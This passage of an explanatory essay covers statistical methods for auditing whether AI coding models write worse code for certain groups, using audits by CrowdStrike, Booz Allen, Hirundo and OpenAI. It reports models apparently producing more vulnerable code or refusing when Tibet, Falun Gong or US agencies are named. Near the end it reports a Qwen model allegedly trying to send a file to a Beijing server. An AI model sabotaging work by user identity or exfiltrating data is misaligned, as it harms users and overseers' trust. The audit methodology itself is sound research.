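Multiple testing is a bigger problem in CrowdStrike's audit, which compared 120 configurations with one baseline. If none of them had any effect, about six would still be significant at the 5% level, and about three of those would show worse code. The company doesn't say how many configurations had significant effects or whether it corrected for the number of tests.

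The rise from 19% to 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet has a p-value of about 0.03 if each rate comes from 250 independent outputs. That is well above the Bonferroni threshold for 120 tests, which is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Even if CrowdStrike's 19% had no measurement error, the p-value would be about 0.004, nearly ten times the threshold. Comparing the 27.2% with the 22.8% reported for an industrial control system with no place named gives a p-value of about 0.26.

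Chance also makes the worst of many configurations look worse than it is. If all 120 configurations had a true rate of 19%, the worst would show a rate of about 25% on average.

One published result, the 42.1% for a control system run by the Islamic State, would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If that figure also comes from 250 outputs, the rise from 22.8% has a p-value of about 0.000003. The true p-value may be larger because the repeats of each task aren't fully independent, but it could be much larger and still fall below the threshold. It is much less troubling for a model to give worse help to a terrorist group than to Tibetans.

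CrowdStrike may already have the data for a much stronger test. If it combined 12 contexts with all nine geopolitical settings, as the total of 121 suggests, each setting has 12 × 250 = 3,000 outputs. The company could compare the average result for Tibet across the 12 contexts with the average for the same contexts when no place is named. Only eight such comparisons are possible, so the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0004 to 0.006.

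With the made-up pilot's variances, pooling would have this effect on power:

| Comparison | Outputs per prompt | Tests to correct for | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 250 | 120 | 11.4 points |
| One setting, pooled over 12 contexts | 3,000 | 8 | 5.5 points |
| One setting, unlimited outputs | Unlimited | 8 | 5.1 points |

The last two rows are close because all 3,000 outputs come from the same 50 tasks. Pooling would also dilute an effect that appears in only one context. If naming Tibet raised the rate by 8 points for industrial control systems and had no effect elsewhere, the average rise would be 0.7 points.

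CrowdStrike's post doesn't say whether it pooled the outputs in this way. The significant effects it claims for Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet could be pooled results, which would be much stronger evidence than the single figure of 27.2%. Publishing the rates for all 121 configurations would settle the question.

### Screening first, then confirming with fresh outputs

An auditor who has no particular group in mind can search in two stages. In the first, the auditor tests many phrases on a few tasks each and selects the ones with the largest drops in quality. In the second, the auditor tests only those phrases on new tasks and corrects for multiple comparisons using only the number selected.

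The next table compares ways to divide CrowdStrike's total of 30,250 outputs, again using the pilot's variances. In the two-stage design, the auditor first runs all 121 configurations on 100 tasks, with one output per task for each configuration. The auditor then runs the 12 worst phrases and the neutral prompt on about 1,400 new tasks. The calculation assumes that only one of the 120 phrases has a real effect.

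| Design | Chance of detecting a 4-point rise | Chance of detecting an 8-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| One stage: 50 tasks, five repeats | 2% | 32% |
| One stage: 250 tasks, one output each | 4% | 49% |
| Two stages | 53% | 96% |

The two-stage design does much better because it stops generating outputs for phrases that show no sign of an effect. Its main drawback is that it needs about 1,500 tasks, which may be expensive to write. It can also miss a real but small effect in the first stage. A phrase that causes a 4-point rise would reach the second stage only about 59% of the time.

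The results of the first stage must not count as evidence in the second. Even if none of the 120 phrases had any effect, the 12 selected would appear to be about 4.6 points worse than average because the auditor picked the worst. The second stage also needs new tasks, because if a phrase did badly due to a quirk in a few of the original tasks, new outputs on those tasks would repeat the quirk. Cherian and Candès recommend a similar split when there are too many possible groups to list, with half the data used to find groups worth testing and the other half used to test them.

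The LiveCodeBench audit could serve as a first stage, with the junior, non-binary developer from India as the only description to retest. Two new runs of that description and two of the neutral prompt would take 4,220 outputs, about a fifth of the original number for Gemini. A single comparison chosen in advance would need no correction for multiple testing. If the noise comes from sampling, the new runs could detect a drop of 2.0 points on the same 1,055 problems, slightly smaller than the shrunken estimate of 2.3.

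## Making a null result informative

A null result is a finding of no significant drop. It can mean that naming the group makes no difference to quality, or that the audit had too little statistical power to detect the difference.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding. The trial had only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. Even if the treatments had differed by as much as doctors cared about, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, the same as if they had not differed at all. The trial's researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

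The LiveCodeBench audit by Gupta and colleagues has a milder example. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.71 points lower under the description of a senior, non-binary developer from India than under the neutral prompt (p = 0.10). The published odds ratio implies that the model solved 63 problems only under the neutral prompt and 45 only under this description. The 95% interval therefore runs from a rise of 0.2 points to a drop of 3.6 points, and a 3.6-point drop would be as large as the biggest in the audit.

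Inconclusive results can still be useful when combined. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, of which only five were statistically significant. Together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Auditors can pool small audits in the same way if they publish the estimate and standard error from each one.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

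After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate "observed power", which is the power their test would have if the true effect equaled the one they measured. The reasoning is that a null result is more convincing when power was high. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment.

The p-value determines observed power. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives observed power of about 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 25%, and a p-value of 0.50 gives 10%. Observed power is therefore low after almost any null result, however large the audit. In the comparison for the senior man from Spain, the drop was only 0.19 points and observed power is 5%, yet the comparison had about an 85% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points.

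Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. An audit with 80% power misses one in five drops of the size it was designed to find. For the senior, non-binary developer from India, the minimum detectable effect was about 2.8 points. Using that figure as a limit would rule out a drop of 3 points, but the interval for that description includes 3 points.

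If an auditor requires a non-significant result before declaring two prompts equivalent, collecting more data makes it harder to show that a difference is small, when it should make it easier. Suppose an audit of 100,000 problems finds a drop of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1. The drop is significant, so the auditor can't declare the prompts equivalent, even though the 95% confidence interval shows that the drop is probably no more than half a point.

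Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) accepts the argument against using observed power to interpret a single null result, but disputes applying that argument more widely. It points out that collecting data doesn't change a study's true power, and that an effect estimate too noisy for judging an old study is also too noisy for planning a new one. In its example, a study had an estimated power of 65%, but given the uncertainty in the effect, the true power could have been anywhere from 6% to 99%. Neither point supports using observed power to interpret one audit that found nothing.

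Calculating power for a drop chosen independently of the results is still legitimate, and sometimes it is all a reader can do. If a publication reports only "no noticeable difference", a reader can calculate how often a test of that size would have missed a drop that matters. If the results are available, a confidence interval is better because it uses them.

### Three ways to show that a drop is small

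The simplest way to make a null result informative is to report the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the interval includes a drop as large as the smallest effect of interest, the audit hasn't ruled out a drop that matters, whatever the p-value.

A non-inferiority test turns this check into a formal test. Its null hypothesis is that the drop is at least as large as a margin, so the auditor has to produce evidence that the model treats the group well enough:

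1. Fix the margin before collecting data, usually at the smallest effect of interest.
2. Subtract the measured drop from the margin and divide by the standard error.
3. If the result is above 1.645, reject the hypothesis that the drop is as large as the margin.

The cut-off is 1.645 because the whole 5% significance level lies on one side.

An equivalence test also rules out a rise as large as the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests:

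1. Fix a margin in each direction.
2. Run the non-inferiority test against the largest acceptable drop.
3. Run the same test against the largest acceptable rise.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests pass.

An equivalence test made of two one-sided tests is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. A non-inferiority test is enough if the auditor only wants to know whether a group gets worse work, but an equivalence test is better if favouring a group would also be a problem.

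The smallest difference in the LiveCodeBench audit is a useful example. For the senior man from Spain, the pass rate fell by 0.19 points (p = 0.92), with 57 + 55 = 112 discordant problems:

standard error = √((112/1055 − 0.0019²) / 1055) = 1.00 point

The 95% interval runs from a drop of 2.2 points to a rise of 1.8. The 90% interval runs from a drop of 1.8 to a rise of 1.5, so the result supports equivalence with a 2-point margin (p = 0.036) but not with a 1-point margin (p = 0.21). These margins are only illustrations, because Gupta and colleagues didn't set any in advance.

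Even the 2-point result is fragile. It would fail a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level, which medical regulators usually expect. The observed drop was also the smallest of 18, so chance probably made it look smaller than it is, and the shrunken estimate was about 1.1 points. None of the other 17 descriptions would pass the 2-point test even at the 5% level.

Lakens describes four possible outcomes when researchers run both an ordinary test and an equivalence test. With a margin of 2 points, all four appear in results already discussed:

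| Outcome | Example | Change in points | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, not significantly different | Senior man, Spain | −0.2 | −1.8 to 1.5 | −2.2 to 1.8 |
| Significantly different, not equivalent | Junior, non-binary, India | −3.6 | −5.3 to −1.9 | −5.6 to −1.6 |
| Both | Men chosen for unfavourable outcomes in Rozado's study, compared with 50% | +1.3 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
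| Neither | Senior, non-binary, India | −1.7 | −3.3 to −0.1 | −3.6 to 0.2 |

An auditor who gets "neither" should call the result inconclusive, not negative.

### How many tasks it takes to rule out a drop

For one output per prompt on each task, the number of tasks in a non-inferiority test is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × ψ / margin² = 6.18 × ψ / margin²

As before, ψ is the share of discordant pairs. The formula gives 80% power if naming the group truly makes no difference. The table assumes that 11% of pairs are discordant:

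| Claim | Tasks for a 2-point margin | Tasks for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| One group: no drop as large as the margin | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| One group: no drop or rise as large as the margin | 2,400 | 9,400 |
| 18 groups: a separate claim about each, with no drop as large as the margin | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 18 groups: one claim that none has a drop as large as the margin | 4,200 | 16,700 |

The equivalence test needs more tasks than the non-inferiority test because chance can push the estimate too far in either direction. Lakens's formula therefore uses 1.282 instead of 0.842.

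Testing more groups raises the requirement in two ways. If the auditor wants to name the individual groups that passed, each one is another chance to clear a group wrongly, so the table applies a Bonferroni correction. If the auditor claims only that all 18 groups passed, no correction is needed, because a group with a real drop would have to pass its own test for the claim to be wrong. But with 80% power for each group and independent tests, all 18 would pass only about 2% of the time. Each test needs nearly 99% power for an 80% chance that they all pass. Using the same neutral run for every comparison correlates the results, which lowers the requirement somewhat. Even so, running 4,200 tasks under 19 prompts produces about 80,000 outputs.

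All these numbers assume the true drop is zero. If it is 1 point and the margin is 2, a non-inferiority test for one group needs about 6,800 tasks instead of 1,700, because the gap between the true drop and the margin is 1 point instead of 2.

The LiveCodeBench audit was too small to rule out drops reliably. The next table shows how often a comparison with 1,055 problems and the same noise would reach each conclusion, using a 2-point margin:

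| True drop | Rules out a 2-point drop | Finds a significant drop | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 64% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 1 point | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| 2 points | 5% | 51% | 44% |
| 3 points | 0.4% | 85% | 15% |

A comparison of this size would rarely clear a group with a 3-point drop, but it would also fail to clear about a third of groups with no drop.

Researchers can produce a table like this by simulation. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, which reports psychology experiments that found no effect, simulated 10,000 experiments for each of several designs. Its tests used a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. With a sample of 57 and a true effect of 0.51 standard deviations, about 90% of the simulations gave evidence for the effect at the stricter threshold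 and almost none gave evidence against it. With a sample of 30 and an effect of 0.335, 26% gave evidence for the effect and 72% were ambiguous. A null result would therefore be informative from the larger design but mean little from the smaller one.

### Positive controls

Power calculations assume that the audit works as planned. But a script might leave the group's name out of the prompt, or the grader might overlook the flaws that matter. Either fault can produce a null result with a reassuringly narrow interval. A positive control is a known drop in quality that the auditor introduces on purpose to check that the audit can find it.

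Suppose 20% of neutral outputs are vulnerable and the smallest effect of interest is a rise of 4 points. The auditor can run a control like this:

1. Generate a second set of neutral outputs, as many as each group will have.
2. Choose 5% of them at random and add a security flaw to each.
3. Label the whole set as the outputs for an invented group, without telling the graders or the analyst.
4. Extract, mask, grade and analyse these outputs exactly like the others.

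About 80% of the altered programs were secure before, so the true rate of insecure programs rises by 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percentage points. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.91, the audit should show a rise of about 3.3 points before correction for grader error.

The auditor has to generate new outputs for the second set. If the auditor instead adds flaws to copies of the original outputs, the other 95% match exactly and the usual noise between outputs disappears. The control would then succeed even in an audit with far too few outputs.

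An audit can also miss a single control by chance. With 80% power, it should detect about 16 of 20 separate controls, and it would detect 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The size of the control also matters, because an audit that detects when every program is broken may still miss a 4-point rise.

The planted flaws should resemble the ones the auditor fears. In an example CrowdStrike published, DeepSeek-R1's payment code for a financial institution in Tibet had secret values written directly into the program and used an insecure method to read users' data. The output also included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. A control that copies this claim along with the flaws would test whether such assurances easily sway the grader.

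Editing outputs doesn't test whether the group's name reached the model. The auditor also needs a control that changes the prompt, such as an instruction to skip input checks on a random tenth of the tasks. The auditor can't know in advance how much this instruction will lower quality, so they have to measure the drop separately, for example by having people inspect the altered tasks.

A successful control shows only that the audit can find a particular kind of flaw, at a particular rate, on the tasks it used. The model's output quality could still drop for a phrase the auditor never tried, or on another kind of task. In CrowdStrike's follow-up, the website for a Uyghur community had working password storage and an admin panel, but no check on who could open the panel. An audit of short functions would miss that flaw even if its controls succeeded.

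### The attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's finding

The failed replication by gersonkroiz, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how hard it is to interpret a null result without these checks. The work was part of a research training programme called MATS. It compared two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases with a control in several ways:

| Test | Size | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's approach | 20 tasks, five outputs each | A model graded security from 1 to 5 | No noticeable difference |
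| Simpler grading | Not stated | A model answered a yes-or-no question about a flaw specific to the task | No noticeable difference |
| Ordinary programming | Not stated | Whether DeepSeek-R1 solved LiveCodeBench problems and custom software tasks | Solved normally |
| CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark | 282 samples | Static analysis | No noticeable difference |

The post gives no failure rates or intervals for the individual phrases. Its author notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the team had no background in security.

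The commenter who noticed the 85% vulnerability rate among the control outputs first suggested that the tasks were too hard or that the grader was wrongly marking code as vulnerable. The author replied that grades of 3 or more counted as vulnerable, and that other versions of the tasks and the grading prompt had not helped. After reading some of the programs, the commenter concluded that the grader was right and that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time, but added that trigger words might still make the code slightly worse.

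The replication's 85% rate of vulnerable programs creates a ceiling effect, because it can rise by at most 15 points, and a realistic rise would be much smaller. CrowdStrike's increase from 19% to 27.2% multiplied the odds of a vulnerable program by 1.59, and the same change in odds would raise the replication's rate only to 90%. If the effect instead scales with the share of secure programs, which fell by about a tenth in CrowdStrike's test, the replication's share would fall from 15% to 13.5%, a change of 1.5 points.

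With 100 outputs per phrase, an unpaired test would detect a rise from 85% to 90% only about 19% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 680 outputs per phrase. If the commenter's first suspicion was right and most of the 85% were false alarms, grader error would shrink an 8.2-point rise to about 1.5 points, which would take about 8,500 outputs per phrase to detect reliably.

A positive control would have revealed this before the main test. Adding flaws to a random 5% of outputs raises the true vulnerability rate by 4 points when 20% are already vulnerable, but by less than 1 point when 85% are. The team could then have chosen tasks with a lower starting rate, or compared average grades, which still change when a program's grade worsens from 4 to 5.

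The replication could mean that CrowdStrike's effect doesn't exist, or that it is specific to CrowdStrike's tasks and grader. Several kinds of test found no effect, including static analysis, which didn't depend on a model's judgement. DeepSeek-R1 also solved the ordinary programming problems normally when the team made the prompt much more hostile to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike's own evidence for Tibet is also weak, since the difference between the results for an industrial control system in Tibet and for one with no location could easily be chance.

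The null result may instead mean that the replication couldn't have detected the effect. The ceiling and the small sample explain the null result in the closest copy of CrowdStrike's test. The 282 samples are better evidence. If the team ran every phrase on all of them, and 11% of pairs were discordant, a paired test could have detected a change of about 5.5 points. An unpaired test with a starting rate of 19% could have detected a change of about 10 points. CrowdStrike's 8.2 points are between these figures, and the 4.4 points that may be due to Tibet are below both. The programming tests measured whether the code worked, which is weak evidence of whether it was secure.

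In the replication's custom software tasks, the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, but the model began to refuse only when the team added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike found a 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, which would probably show up even in a small sample. The two teams' setups must have differed in some important way, such as the tasks, the wording or the copy of the model, and that difference could also have affected the security results. Reproducing the refusals first would have been a natural positive control.

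The second reading explains the null result better, although it isn't evidence that CrowdStrike was right. Suppose a reader thinks the trigger phrases are equally likely to have no effect or to raise the replication's rate from 85% to 90%. A null result from a test with 19% power should lower the reader's belief in the effect only from 50% to about 45%. With 80% power, a null result should lower it to about 17%. The static analysis justifies somewhat more doubt about a big effect, but the post doesn't give enough detail to say how much more.

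Lakens gives an example of a more informative failed replication. One study had found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. Another team later tested 184 people and set its margin at the effect size the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. The team ruled out an effect that large (p = 0.004), so even if a smaller effect exists, the original study was too small to provide good evidence for it.

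The same rule gives a margin of about 5.6 points for CrowdStrike's test, if both rates came from 250 independent outputs. With the variances from the made-up pilot, about 67 tasks with five outputs per phrase would give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large if the true rise were zero. Ruling out the 4.4-point rise for Tibet would take about 110 tasks. Either replication is practical, but the tasks would need a starting failure rate near CrowdStrike's 19%, not 85%.

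## Judging a published audit

Someone who didn't run an audit can still check most of its claims, using a few numbers from the publication. These steps work for most audits:

1. Find the comparison behind the headline, and count the tasks, repeats and outputs on each side of it. The total for the whole audit is usually far larger. CrowdStrike's 30,250 outputs, for example, come to 250 per configuration.
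2. Reconstruct the standard error. For two rates from independent outputs, it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). If the publication includes a 95% interval, divide its width by 3.92. If it has only a gap and an exact p-value, convert the p-value to a z-score and divide the gap by it.
3. Multiply the standard error by 2.8 to get the minimum detectable effect, and compare it with the smallest drop that matters.
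4. Count every comparison the auditor could have reported, including other groups, models and measures of quality.
5. Subtract the graded outputs from the generated ones, and find out what happened to the rest.
6. Decide whether the result supports a drop, rules out a drop that matters, or does neither. Then note which tasks, wordings and model versions it covers.

Many publications leave out the counts needed for the first step, but the reader can use the largest count that fits the published description. If even that count is too small, the audit can't support the claim. If it is large enough, the claim may be right, but the reader can't confirm it.

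### Booz Allen's US government prompt

*What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a May 2026 test of four Chinese models and one American model by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130% higher when the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency. Scores rose by 20% and 5% for two other Chinese models, did not change for the fourth, and fell by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

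The main report of Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* mentions more than 2,800 trials, while its technical appendix gives a total of 3,389 and says the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. The appendix describes five models, eight tasks, 27 versions of the system prompt (one of them a baseline with no customer) and two languages. Running every combination once would take 2,160 trials, so most combinations could have been run only once or twice. On average, the firm scored between seven and eight outputs for each pairing of model and system prompt.

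Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the 130% figure may rest on more outputs than that average. If it comes only from the firm's example, an admin console, each side of the comparison had at most 15 outputs. If it pools all seven tasks that involve writing or changing code, each side had at most 105. The firm stresses that each condition needs enough repeats to average out random variation, but it doesn't publish how many it ran for any condition, or any uncertainty intervals or significance tests.

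For a rough estimate, suppose that programs written for the baseline prompt average two flaws each and that flaws occur independently. The 95% interval for Qwen3-Coder's increase would then run from 50% to 253% with 15 outputs per side, and from 96% to 170% with 105. An increase this large could therefore be real even if the sample was small.

The smaller increases are harder to detect. On the same assumptions, detecting a 20% rise with 80% power takes about 220 outputs per side, and detecting a 5% rise takes about 3,200, more than three times as many as Booz Allen scored in the entire study. Yet Booz Allen's press release, *First head-to-head analysis finds Chinese LLMs produced and obfuscated vulnerable code* (2026), claims "significantly more vulnerable code" from three of the four Chinese models. If Claude's 18% decrease was due to chance, a 20% increase could easily be too, but if it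 was real, naming a US agency can change a model's code for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

The fourth step weakens even the Qwen3-Coder result. Comparing 26 prompts with the baseline on five models makes 130 comparisons in English alone, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004. With 15 outputs per side, the 130% increase would have a p-value of about 0.0001, which is below the threshold. But flaws in the same program tend to occur together, and if this doubled the variance of the flaw counts, the p-value would rise to about 0.007, well above the threshold.

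About 70% of the trials have no score. Booz Allen attributes this to refusals, but they probably aren't the whole explanation. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports refusal rates that average 35% across the five models on the mock government tasks that Booz Allen designed to be sensitive in China. Some trials asked for a security review of existing code, so they produced no new program to score. The appendix also states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of these tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows an average refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

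The baseline prompt names no customer, so the increase could come from naming any government agency. Booz Allen's design also included prompts for four harmless customers, such as a local restaurant, and for a Chinese central government agency, which would be a much better comparison. The firm publishes no vulnerability scores for any of them. Its results justify a closer look at Qwen3-Coder, but they don't show that the model writes worse code because the customer is American.

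### Hirundo's two defence contractors

In October 2026, Hirundo, an AI security company, repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web service, changing only the customer (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The service lets users sign up, log in and store a secret. A program then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits, so the score didn't depend on a model's rating of the code.

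The company built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*. The comparison is cleaner than CrowdStrike's or Booz Allen's because only the contractor's nationality changes.

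standard error = √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 190) = 4.9 points

The 95% interval for the 11-point gap runs from 1.4 to 20.6 points, and the p-value is about 0.02. With 190 apps per side, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 13.7 points, and the chance of detecting a true 11-point gap is about 62%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 290 apps per side.

Whether 0.02 is convincing depends on which test Hirundo planned. The company highlights three gaps: one between the contractors, one in which apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets, and one between the US contractor and neutral customers when the prompt also asked for secure code. The published design allows at least 14 such comparisons, with six pairs of customers for each of two kinds of flaw, plus two more with the security instruction. The contractor gap would not be statistically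 significant after a correction for 14 tests, or even for three. It needs no correction if Hirundo chose it in advance as the main test.

Missing outputs could matter here too. Hirundo tested every app that ran, whereas the benchmark's public ranking counts only apps that pass a full check of their functions. Luria sensibly explains that the stricter rule would have excluded most of this small model's apps. But 190 is the number of apps built, and the two percentages may cover only the apps that ran. If so, and if fewer than about 144 ran on each side, the gap would no longer be significant.

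All 380 apps in the experiment came from a single task. The repeats are independent trials of that task, so the simple formula for the standard error is appropriate, but the result can't show what happens on other tasks. The task comes from *BAXBENCH* (2025), which has 28 scenarios and 392 tasks, so a broader test would not have required writing new ones. Spreading the apps over many tasks would have made the result far more useful.

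Booz Allen's 130% is the increase in the average number of flaws per program, while Hirundo's 19% is the increase in the share of programs with at least one flaw. If that average rose from 2 to 4.6 and flaws occurred independently, that share would rise from 86% to 99%, a relative increase of about 14%. The two results are therefore compatible, although Hirundo compared prompts naming two different contractors and Booz Allen compared prompts naming an agency with prompts naming no customer.

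Hirundo's second claim is weaker. The company altered the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it reports that all three gaps disappeared. Even if the contractor gap fell to exactly zero, its 95% interval would still extend almost 10 points in each direction with 190 apps per side. Showing that the alteration removed the gap also requires comparing the 11-point gap before it with the assumed gap of zero after it. The difference between those gaps has a standard error of about 6.9 points and a p-value of about 0.11. Finding a significant gap in one model and none in another is not enough to show that the models differ.

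Luria also writes that the experiment "proves the vulnerability is in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training. Running the model on Hirundo's own machines rules out interference by an online service, but CrowdStrike had already done that with DeepSeek-R1.

### Why significant results from weak audits exaggerate

With 190 apps per side, an observed gap has to reach about 9.6 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 5 points, an audit of this size would detect it about 18% of the time, and the significant results would average about 12 points. Hirundo's 11 points could therefore reflect a large true gap or a much smaller one exaggerated by chance.

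The LiveCodeBench audit by Gupta and colleagues has the same problem. Suppose every description lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate by 1.66 points, the average in that audit, and each comparison had a standard error of 1.02 points. A measured drop would have to exceed 2.991 × 1.02 = 3.05 points to pass the Bonferroni correction for 18 tests. Each comparison would have about a 9% chance of passing, and any that passed would overstate the true drop by a factor of at least 1.8. The drops that passed would average about 3.5 points. The one drop that passed in the real audit was 3.6 points, about what we'd expect even if that description were no worse than the others.

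Statisticians call this overstatement a type M error, where M stands for magnitude. It depends on power, as this table shows for a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| Power | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true effect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.7 |

An audit with very low power can also get the direction of an effect wrong, which is called a type S error (S for sign). If naming a group raised the vulnerability rate by only 1 point, a comparison like CrowdStrike's, with a standard error of 3.75 points, would be significant about 6% of the time. More than a fifth of those significant results would wrongly show a lower vulnerability rate when the group is named.

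A reader who wants to allow for exaggeration needs a plausible effect size from outside the audit, such as an earlier audit's estimate or a judgement about what is realistic, because the audit's own estimate is the number in doubt. A company that tests several models and writes about the most striking result makes the problem worse, because it selects for exaggeration twice, first by requiring significance and then by choosing the largest gap.

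### OpenAI's study of users' names

Large samples greatly reduce this exaggeration. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's first name, which the product can store between conversations. The OpenAI team generated new responses to the opening messages of real chats as if the user had a different name. They covered six models, millions of chats, and names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

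"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no statistically significant differences in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity, by gender or race. To interpret a null result like this, a reader needs the number of pairs behind each test. Suppose a test used 100,000 pairs of answers marked right or wrong, and in 11% of the pairs one answer was right and the other wrong. That test could detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points. If the same pairs were spread evenly over the study's 66 types of task, a test within one type could detect only differences of about 2.4 points or more. A large total sample can therefore rule out a small average drop without ruling out a larger drop on one type of task.

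A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for a particular model and task. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs across random English prompts, but in more than 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, for a story, a rate at least 20 times as high.

The stereotype measure also handles random variation well. A model might suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John by chance, then do the reverse on the next attempt. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If 0.3% of pairs showed a stereotype and 0.2% showed its reverse, the net rate would be 0.1%, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 39,000 pairs. An audit with a few hundred outputs is far too small to detect such an effect.

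A language model graded the responses, and the team compared its ratings with those of a diverse group of people. The ratings agreed closely on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones. Random grading errors tend to hide differences, so the low rates of racial stereotypes are weaker evidence than the low rates for gender.

The study is a much better guide to everyday use than an audit with a few invented tasks, since its prompts came from real users. But a first name is a weaker signal than a sentence about Tibet or Falun Gong, and many names don't clearly indicate a group. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. So the study is good evidence that names had little effect on average quality in those products, and it doesn't contradict the claims about politically sensitive groups.

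### What an audit should publish

All three organisations had an interest in the result. OpenAI was testing its own product, Hirundo offers the altered model as a remedy, and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. These interests give readers more reason to want enough detail to check the findings, though they don't make the findings wrong.

The auditor should write and date a plan before collecting any data, and publish it. It should state the smallest drop that matters, the main comparison, the number of tasks and repeats, the pass mark, the treatment of refusals and the rule for stopping. With such a plan, a reader of Hirundo's post could tell whether the contractor gap was the main test or one of 14.

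An audit should report results for every group, model and measure it tested, including those that showed no effect. Every estimate needs an interval that accounts for repeats of the same task. Booz Allen deserves credit for printing the wording of its 27 prompts, although it removed the company names from six. Others can repeat the test with the remaining 21, but a vulnerability score for each prompt would have been even more useful.

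The most important thing for an auditor to publish is a file with one row per output, listing the task, prompt, repeat, model version, date and grade, with refusals and failures marked. Readers can use it to calculate the intervals, run a paired test and check the missing outputs themselves. Even for CrowdStrike's 30,250 outputs per model, this would be a modest spreadsheet.

The raw outputs let readers check the grades too. A dispute in October 2026 shows why this is useful, although it wasn't about a group audit. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that critics suspected Cohere of steering the model towards this behaviour. Cohere then released the raw records of its tests. According to IBTimes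 UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, it also published a script for reproducing the behaviour, and at least one early sceptic went through the records.

Some auditors have good reasons to withhold raw outputs. Eloundou and colleagues couldn't release private conversations, so they took their published examples from two public chat collections and described their method in enough detail for others to apply it elsewhere. Auditors of coding models rarely have this problem, because the tasks are invented and the programs contain no personal data.
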